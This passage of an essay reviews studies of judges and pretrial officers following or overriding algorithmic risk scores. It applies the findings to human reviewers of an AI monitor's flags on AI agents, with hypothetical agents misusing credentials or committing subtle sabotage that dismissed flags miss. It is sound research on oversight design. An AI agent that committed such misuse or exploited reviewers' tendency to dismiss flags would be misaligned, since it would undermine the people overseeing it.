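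Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total fell below a cut-off, they ticked a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then divert the defendant from jail to probation, or from prison to either probation or a shorter term in jail.

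*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases that had one. Judges stayed within the sentencing guidelines in about 80% of all felony cases. Virginia judges must give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed, so a judge could choose jail without explaining why. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a range of sentences is easier to comply with than a single recommendation. Still, the difference is what one would expect if people follow advice less often when they can ignore it without giving reasons.

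Court staff sometimes did not calculate the score at all. Only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible had one. Part of that gap comes from imperfect records, but commission staff said the score was more likely to be missing when the prosecution and defence had already agreed a sentence.

Yet the scores did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off. These people posed almost the same risk, but only those just below the cut-off had the tick, so any sudden difference in their sentences should come from the tick. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In a later appendix to the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the gap in sentence length at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was just under 11 months.

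To find the overall effect, they compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the years before and after July 2002. This removes any change that affected everyone, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. They found no change in how many eligible defendants were locked up or for how long. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

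The legislature meant the score only to shorten sentences, but judges also seem to have taken the lack of a tick as a warning and sentenced people without one more harshly. Reviewers could misread a monitor's output in the same way, for example by treating a low severity rating as a finding that the agent did nothing wrong.

Imprisoning more high-scoring people and fewer low-scoring people should have reduced crime if judges learned something new from the scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate in 2019 was that the share of eligible defendants convicted of another felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. An estimate in the 2023 appendix puts the increase at 0.8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the scores led to no detectable gains in public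 safety or reductions in incarceration.

The tick mattered less over time. The difference at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, then shrank, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later years (through 2017).

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and did not find it useful. Judges came to divert low-risk defendants less often, which counts against the idea that they had learned to identify such defendants and no longer needed the tool. The commission raised the cut-off slightly in 2004, which let somewhat riskier people into the low-risk group, but too few to explain much of the decline.

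### Distrust, weak scores and different aims

Some Virginia judges had no faith in the scores. One judge, asked about risk assessment, replied, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience.

The judge had a point. According to the 2023 appendix, when one person who went on to reoffend was compared with one who did not, the score ranked the reoffender higher about 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with more information and reached only 59%. Pretrial tools do better, scoring between 64% and 73% on the same measure in the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. But a Virginia judge who ignored the sentencing score lost little information, so it would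 be a mistake to assume that professionals would treat a highly accurate monitor the same way.

Other judges may have believed the scores but decided on different grounds. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times added only 9. On those two facts alone, a 25-year-old with no record scored worse than a 50-year-old who had been jailed five times. This is defensible as a prediction, because young people commit more crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and judges diverted young defendants more often than older ones with the same score.

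A company would need a different remedy for each of these explanations. If reviewers dismiss flags because they distrust the monitor, a better monitor with a visible record of being right should persuade them. If they dismiss flags because they have different aims, improving the monitor's accuracy won't help, because a reviewer can accept that the agent misused the credential and still dismiss the case on the grounds that no harm came of it. The company would instead have to agree with its reviewers on what counts as serious.

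### Evidence from other courts

Kentucky and Virginia might be unusual. New Jersey also adopted risk assessment, as part of a much larger bail reform, and its jail population fell dramatically. Stevenson and Doleac think this may be because New Jersey's governors, who appoint its judges, supported the reform. In Kentucky, voters elect the judges.

Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, pooled 22 observational studies of what happens when courts and prisons adopt these tools. The results, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report them, are more favorable to the tools than those from either state. The odds of being locked up fell to 0.63 times their previous level, and the odds of reoffending fell to 0.85 times theirs. If half of defendants had been locked up before, that share would fall to about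 39%. If 20% had reoffended, that share would fall to about 17.5%.

These figures are only weak evidence against the idea that judges ignore the scores. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Such studies could mislead because a court may adopt a risk tool when it already wants to lock up fewer people, and it might then have done so without the tool.

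In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, measured how often judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant. They found that 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from the recommendation, it was often because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool's formula does. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped to predict how often they complied, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they knew about the judges.

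The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the low followers complied more often, they could release more people and reduce racial disparities without making the public less safe. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because judges who choose to follow a tool may differ in other ways from judges who are pushed to follow it. But it does suggest that the low followers' extra detentions did little to improve public safety.

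The evidence from these courts and the size of the effect therefore vary a good deal, but none of it shows judges letting the score decide for them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance." They also cite an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their answers in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They argue that Virginia's declining use of its scores should ease fears that such tools cause automation bias.

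### Do frequent overrides rule out over-reliance?

The conclusion about modest effects is well supported, but the conclusion about over-reliance does not follow from it, because someone who rejects most of a machine's advice may still accept some that is wrong.

Judges in Virginia followed 44% of recommendations, but that rate doesn't show whether they followed the correct ones. If 60 of every 100 recommendations were correct, the 44 that judges followed could all be correct, or they could include all 40 of the wrong ones.

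Virginia's cut-off provides more direct evidence. The score barely separates reoffenders from everyone else, so a one-point difference is almost no evidence about a defendant. Yet for about 6 in every 100 defendants near the cut-off, whether the box was ticked decided whether they were locked up. Judges weighing each case on its own facts would have treated defendants just above and just below the cut-off alike. They may have followed the tick out of respect for the legislature's policy rather than trust in the prediction, which would be a good reason. But they were still deferring, even though they rejected most of the recommendations they received.

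An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In Virginia, the average sentence for nonviolent offenders did not change, although some people got longer sentences because of the score and others got shorter ones. A separate score for sex offenders could only make the guidelines harsher, since a high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. Offenders just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced the score, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges cover for leniency.

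Averages also hide differences between people. If half of a company's reviewers followed every flag and the other half followed none, the company would record a 50% follow rate and might conclude that its staff used the monitor with healthy scepticism, even though none of them were judging the cases.

Judges who resist algorithms are also probably not thinking everything through for themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, who found that judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In later research by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple two-factor rule best matched the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Judges who overrule a risk score may therefore be taking a different shortcut. A reviewer who overrules a monitor could do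 the same, for example by accepting the agent's own account of why it used the credential.

The evidence for a decline over time comes from one state, Virginia, and one weak score. It shows that automation bias does not always grow with use, contrary to what the theory of over-reliance predicts. It can't show what happens when a score is nearly always right, because Virginia's never was. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more studies that follow judges over time, and note that the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

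### What the view predicts for flags

If reviewers behave like these judges, they will dismiss a large share of flags, including many correct ones. They will pay the monitor most attention in the first months after the company introduces it, and dismiss more of its flags as they gain experience. They will also differ widely, so whether anyone investigates a case will depend heavily on which reviewer opens it.

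A rising dismissal rate would not confirm the prediction by itself, because reviewers may be getting better at recognising false alarms. Suppose 60 of every 100 flags are right, and a reviewer escalates 80 of them in the first month and 50 a year later. If 46 of those 50 are right and 4 are false alarms, the reviewer has become very good at telling the two apart. If 30 are right and 20 are false alarms, the same mix as in all 100 flags, the reviewer is doing no better than chance. On this view, the result would be closer to the second case, as when hospital staff who see too many alerts begin to ignore the important ones too.

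Reviewers should be most likely to overrule or ignore the monitor where ignoring a flag is easiest. A reviewer who can close a case with one click is like a Virginia judge who can disregard a ticked box, while one who must write down why the flag is wrong is closer to a judge departing from the guidelines. Reviewers should be least likely to dismiss flags where the monitor has been accurate on cases they have checked, because much of the judges' scepticism about the scores was warranted.

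This evidence is hard to apply to AI monitors. The recommendations that judges in Kentucky and Virginia so often rejected were to be lenient, and judges rejected them by being stricter. A flag on an AI agent is a recommendation to be suspicious, and a reviewer rejects it by letting the case go. If the judges were resisting advice from a machine, reviewers should dismiss flags. But if the judges were choosing whichever option seemed safer, reviewers with the same instinct should escalate them. The override rates in the two states fit both explanations, because the stricter decision that overruled the recommendation was usually also the one that seemed safer.

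## The case that blame and defaults decide whether people defer

The third view is that people follow a machine's advice when doing so protects them from blame and go against it when following it would expose them to blame, and that their opinion of the machine matters less. This could explain why Kentucky's judges rejected most of the recommendations to be lenient but still changed some of their decisions because of them.

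Blame depends on which mistakes other people can see. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may be in the newspaper the next day, while a needless detention stays hidden. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that lenders are in the same position, because a bad loan is obvious but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People in such jobs have a reason to be harsh even when they think leniency is probably right.

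Defaults matter too. A default is what happens if nobody objects, so accepting it takes little effort and rarely needs explaining.

### Adding a recommendation to a risk score

Courts often introduce risk scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges already had the scores when the 2011 law added recommendations, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could measure the effect of the recommendations alone. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, and the state calculated risk the same way throughout that period.

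Within a day of an arrest, a court employee called a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer had already scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on twelve yes-or-no questions, and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge did not hear the score, and decided within minutes. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for anyone with 13 points or fewer (low or moderate risk). It made no recommendation for higher scores. To override a recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

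About 90% of cases qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, but judges had been releasing people on those terms in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only people with 3 points or fewer. The legislature set the cutoff at 13 points because it wanted more leniency, not because the scores required it.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, who never got a recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The same law required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright excluded those offences.

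High-risk defendants differ from other defendants, though, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. After the law, defendants with 13 points got a recommendation and those with 14 did not.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge could hear about a defendant with 13 points | "Moderate" | "Moderate", plus the recommendation |
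| What the judge could hear about a defendant with 14 points | "High" | "High" |
| Gap at the cut-off in release without money bail | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap after the law. The word "high" may alarm a judge, and people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the later gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released only 16% of people with a score of 14 without requiring money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

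The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could previously leave out of the conversation. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the levels and the recommendations at the same time, which complicates the estimate. Albright estimated how often judges were already using the levels by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that they were doing so in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Earlier versions of the paper put this increase as high as 50%.

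The 80% figure is rough because it relies on less than three months of decisions from before the law. Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk points, and this simpler check supports the main result. Judges could see that these people were low risk without any label, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Reputational cover as a cost comparison

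Albright argues that judges who already knew a defendant's risk level still changed their decisions in response to a recommendation because it changed the consequences they would face for a mistake.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a chance *p* that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. If that happens after a lenient decision, the judge suffers an amount of blame *B*. Setting money bail has an expected cost to the judge too, *D*, because it may put someone in jail who did not need to be there. The judge will be lenient when

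*p* × *B* < *D*

In an invented example, *p* is 20%, *B* is 100 and *D* is 15. The expected blame for leniency is 20, which is more than 15, so the judge sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends leniency. If the defendant is rearrested, the judge can now say that the decision followed the state's advice, so *B* falls to 60. The expected blame falls to 12, and the judge releases the defendant. The judge still thinks the chance of trouble is 20%, but will now accept a risk of up to 25% (15 divided by 60) instead of 15%.

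Albright called this protection "reputational cover" in earlier versions of the paper. In McKay's article, Albright says that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The cover was partial, since judges still required money bail from roughly half of the people to whom the recommendation applied.

A recommendation can also make it riskier to decide otherwise. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that predicts self-harm, imagined being told that someone was high risk and said, "you're just going to let them go?" *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability for medical AI, concludes that following the machine's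 recommendation appears to be the legally safer choice.

The therapist's position is the closest of these to that of someone reviewing AI flags, because both receive a warning from a machine. A warning makes the riskier choice even more dangerous for the person making it, whereas the Kentucky recommendation made that choice safer for the judge.

### How the recommendation widened a racial gap

Defendants with the same score got the same recommendation, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally.

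Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Such a gap can arise even if each judge responds to the recommendation in the same way for both groups. Suppose one judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants and, given the recommendation, releases an extra 20% of each group. Another sees 500 of each and releases an extra 5% of each. Across both judges, release rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants, because most of the white defendants went before the judge who responded more.

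Something like this happened in Kentucky. When Albright's analysis allowed for judges responding differently to the law, the racial gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of that judge's defendants who were Black.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. That fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. Once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant, so judges in cities may have responded less for some other reason. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis.

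A similar pattern could appear in a company whose reviewers work for different managers. If one manager criticises missed problems and another criticises delays, their reviewers could treat identical flags on the two teams' agents quite differently, even if each reviewer is consistent.

### How judges use scores to justify or disown decisions

Albright's records show what judges decided but not why. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan found that judges cited the scores when that was politically useful and set them aside when it was not. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts.

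One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, said that he sometimes used the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall could say that the law and the score guided his decision. Judges began most of the hearings Esthappan watched by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they would say "despite the" score and give their own assessment of the case.

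Judges in one county talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. Judge Jones said the worst nightmare was releasing someone on a low bond who then hurt somebody. Esthappan notes that judges faced no similar political consequences for being too harsh.

Several judges used the scores despite doubting them, so their deference did not simply reflect trust in the tool. Judge Brown wanted to know why a defendant had scored high before agreeing with the recommendation, but also described running into court unprepared and going straight to the number. The second behavior is closer to the theory of over-reliance, and it suggests that time pressure and blame can both affect the same judge.

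Not every departure from a score was about blame either. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long but old criminal record. She also detained a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not include. Both decisions could be good judgement, but the second was also less likely to end up in the newspaper, so watching her decide cannot show whether judgement or avoiding blame mattered.

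Esthappan concludes mainly that judges used the scores to make punishment look legitimate. Judge Hall's example shows that judges can also use the scores to make leniency look legitimate, as Albright's theory predicts for Kentucky. These are the judges' own accounts, and Esthappan did not measure whether the scores changed anyone's release. But people rarely volunteer that they use a tool as an excuse, so the admissions are some evidence that these judges did.

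### The officers who prepare the scores

The person who prepares a recommendation for a judge can also be blamed. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers use a different tool from the state's sentencing score. They can override the tool's recommendation before it reaches the judge if they justify the override in writing.

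Some officers overrode the tool to protect themselves. One said he would recommend against bond for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, because he didn't want a later crime to "come back on me". He preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me". Another recommended against bond for people accused of sexual offences against children because of how it would look, although he said they often had no criminal record.

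The first officer only needed someone above him to make the decision to release, whether or not he believed the defendant was dangerous. A reviewer who escalates an AI system's flag likewise leaves someone else to decide whether to drop it.

Having a recommendation to point to did not make these officers feel safe. In one agency, prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for what the tool recommended. The agency began printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and not the opinion of anyone who worked there. Unlike Kentucky's judges, who could point to a law, these officers could point only to a form they had filled in themselves. A recommendation therefore seems to protect people only if others accept that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

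Virginia's guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers could get around this by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating circumstances, which did not count as an override. One officer also described changing the answers about employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers. An agency that counted only formal overrides would miss both practices.

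Officers also had motives unrelated to blame. One recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she thought they would die if released. Another almost never overrode the tool, because he believed it worked best if people left it alone. The interviews show that fear of blame affects some officers' decisions, but Riley did not count how many officers had each motive.

### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

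Albright inferred reputational cover in Kentucky from a pattern of decisions, but other causes could produce a similar pattern. No study has measured whether judges who followed the recommendation got less blame when a defendant was rearrested.

The most important alternative explanation is that judges learned something from the recommendation. Albright argues that they could not have, because it depended only on a risk level they already knew. But the levels are relative. A judge who hears "moderate" knows that the defendant is riskier than someone rated low, but not whether the chance of trouble is 10% or 40%. When the legislature recommends releasing everyone at that level, the judge might reasonably conclude that the chance is lower than they had assumed. This would lower *p* in the comparison above without changing *B*. The judge would become more lenient whether the recommendation changed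 *p* or *B*.

Albright's correction for judges who had not been using the levels doesn't address this possibility, which also applies to judges who had always used them. The rise among people with no risk points is better evidence against it, since judges had less to learn about these people. But it doesn't settle the question, because judges had been setting money bail for a third of even this group and may have thought them riskier than they were.

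Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they think judges should respect the legislature's stated preference, or because it was the default. Even a two-word reason takes some effort, and having to give one reminds the judge that the decision is unusual. Either explanation would account for more leniency without any change in blame.

Two other findings weakly support this explanation. Albright cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Such an arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, but it reminds judges that they could be blamed if someone they release turns violent. It might also simply make violence easier to imagine. Albright also cites a study by David Hausman of US immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half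 after their risk tool stopped recommending release. This fits the idea that officials had lost a recommendation that protected them from blame, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

The evidence that recommendations change decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that blame is the reason. A better test would give people the same recommendation and vary only whether anyone could trace a mistake back to them. If people defer to avoid blame, the recommendation should affect their decisions much more when mistakes are traceable, but if they are learning from it, the effect should be about the same in both cases.

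### Blame and the reviewer of AI flags

None of these studies involved AI monitors, so this argument is an inference. A reviewer who dismisses a flag that proves to be true may face severe blame, because there is a record of the monitor raising the problem and the reviewer closing the case. A reviewer who escalates a false alarm takes some of colleagues' time and may delay the work of whoever was using the agent, but can also justify the escalation by pointing to the flag.

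The same comparison works here. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the flag is right, *B* the blame they expect for dismissing a true flag, and *C* the blame they expect for escalating a false one. A reviewer who cares only about blame will escalate when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Take the credential case, and suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that it was real misbehaviour. The numbers below are invented.

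| | Company that punishes missed cases | Company that punishes wasted time |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, blame for dismissing a true flag | 100 | 20 |
| *C*, blame for escalating a false alarm | 2 | 10 |
| Expected blame for dismissing | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected blame for escalating | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| What the reviewer does | Escalates | Dismisses |
| Lowest *p* at which the reviewer escalates | About 2% | About 33% |

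The reviewer has the same evidence and the same opinion of the monitor in both companies. In the first, they would escalate many false alarms, and an observer might attribute this to automation bias. In the second, they would dismiss even flags that they think have just under a 33% chance of being true, and they would look like someone who distrusts machines. Both earlier predictions can therefore come true, and either can reverse if the company changes what it criticises people for.

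*B* depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake, as well as on how angry they would be. In courts the visible mistakes are mostly lenient ones, but in AI oversight many could be needless escalations. An investigation usually exposes a needless escalation, whereas nobody may ever discover that a dismissed flag about subtle sabotage was right. Reviewers might therefore drift towards dismissing flags, even at a company that sincerely wants them to be cautious, until a dismissed flag turns out to be the first sign of a serious incident. The theory predicts that escalations would then rise suddenly, even if the monitor hadn't changed.

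The monitor's other outputs can also protect reviewers from blame. For example, if it rates a flag as low severity, a reviewer who closes the case can cite that rating. A written policy allowing reviewers to close such cases would protect them further, much as the Kentucky law protected lenient judges.

The default matters most for cases that nobody has time to judge. When reviewers are too busy to act on a flag, it is dismissed if unreviewed flags expire and escalated if they go to investigators. The theory of over-reliance predicts that busy reviewers will follow more flags, but they would follow fewer if unreviewed flags expired.

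Rewards might change reviewers' behaviour as much as blame does. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes some over-reliance on AI advice to badly designed incentives. In its experiments, adaptive incentives reduced over-reliance and improved decisions, while fixed ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. Virginia's officers did something similar when they kept their formal overrides under the limit and influenced judges by other means. A company that rewarded reviewers for a low or high escalation rate could expect to get that rate without learning whether the reviewers could tell true flags from false ones.

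## Do human overrides improve decisions?

Human overrides don't always correct more mistakes than they introduce, though defenders of human oversight usually assume they do. In one large American city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania did better, because they were less likely to follow a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong.

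### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the override was a mistake, because court records show how defendants behaved only if they were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome.

Released defendants with the same score don't reliably show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If the judge jailed someone because the police report described a threat, that person was probably more dangerous than others with that score. If the judge reacted to something irrelevant, the person probably wasn't, and the records can look the same in both cases.

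Randomly assigning cases to judges is one way around this problem, because each judge then sees roughly the same mix of people. In an invented example, two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases all of them, and 150 miss court or are rearrested. The strict judge releases 800, and 128 of them (16%) miss court or are rearrested. If the strict judge had also released everyone, the total would have been about 150. Only about 22 of the 200 people jailed (11%) would therefore have missed court or been rearrested, so the strict judge jailed people who were safer, on average, than those released.

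### Judges against an algorithm in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this reasoning in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court sat day and night, and its 62 judges worked in rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

Judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new arrests, and release for everyone else.

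| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | How often judges overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

The judges paid attention to the algorithm. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But the judges rejected more than half of its recommendations to detain, which are the closest thing in a court to a flag. Judges who always chose the option that seemed safer would not have rejected so many.

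A judge may override an algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the 80% with the lowest scores. Their measure for each judge is

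Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested, which the study calls misconduct. If Δ is positive, the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky. A judge who ranked people exactly as the algorithm did, but was stricter or more lenient, would have a Δ of zero.

The judge's misconduct rate comes from court records, but the algorithm's has to be estimated because some people it would have released were in jail. For each range of risk scores, Angelova and colleagues plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to the point where a judge would have released everyone. This step is justified because defendants were randomly assigned to judges, so the most lenient judges' defendants resemble everyone else's.

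The estimated misconduct rate if every defendant had been released was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges did release. The people in jail therefore seem to have been no riskier than the people the judges released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. That figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

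The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends heavily on the random assignment of cases to judges. Without it, researchers could only assume the best or the worst about how everyone in jail would have behaved if released, and the share could be anything from 0% to 98%. The estimate depends much less on the method of extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, which makes the algorithm look as bad as possible, the share was still at least 87%.

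Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violence. It therefore seems unlikely that the judges were succeeding at a different aim, such as preventing violence, while caring little about missed court dates. The law in that city also required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. This makes the results easier to interpret than those from Virginia, where judges could reasonably set aside sentencing scores out of mercy for the young.

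The judges' working conditions are a better reason for caution. The judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes and the prosecutor almost never attended, so the judges had little chance to learn anything that was not on paper. Judges who question witnesses or hear full arguments might do better.

Angelova and colleagues cite three studies of other professions, with mixed results. In the first, managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In the second, many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. In the third, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication, perhaps because they knew more.

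### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores, and had similar politics and experience. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to beat the algorithm. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck alone does not explain the differences in performance.

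The better and worse judges used the facts the algorithm already had about equally well. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges made better decisions than the model of them, while the worse judges made worse decisions than theirs. The worse judges would therefore have done better if they had applied their usual habits to those facts and ignored everything else they knew about the case.

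The reports contained several facts that the algorithm did not use. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both facts predict misconduct.

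The worse judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. A useful bail amount depends on what the defendant can afford, which the report did not include. The better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions to address drug and alcohol use.

Angelova and colleagues found that the worse judges became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

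Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse, from distracting noise, such as a defendant's demeanour. The two may be hard to tell apart in a courtroom, which may be why extra information helps some judges and misleads others.

The evidence about why some judges do better is weaker than the evidence that they do. The sorting of judges into better and worse is imprecise, and only 28 judges answered a survey about what they consider. The better judges in the survey put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race. Their answers fit the court records, but don't show that a worse judge would improve by copying the better ones.

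### The Dane County trial

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, but every judge in their study saw its advice. To measure the effect of that advice, researchers have to withhold it from some cases at random. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported the first results of such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they describe as the first of its kind in a real court.

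A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or history. The judge then either released the person on a signed promise to return or required cash bail.

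The main analyses cover 1,891 first arrests. The researchers calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so they could measure how often the judge's decisions matched it anyway. The percentages below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the trial.

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
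|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Release recommendations where the judge set cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail recommendations where the judge released the person | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When shown the algorithm's advice, the judge agreed with it three quarters of the time, but seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The advice changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, though the judge set cash bail equally often with and without it.

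### How the trial compares people with the algorithm
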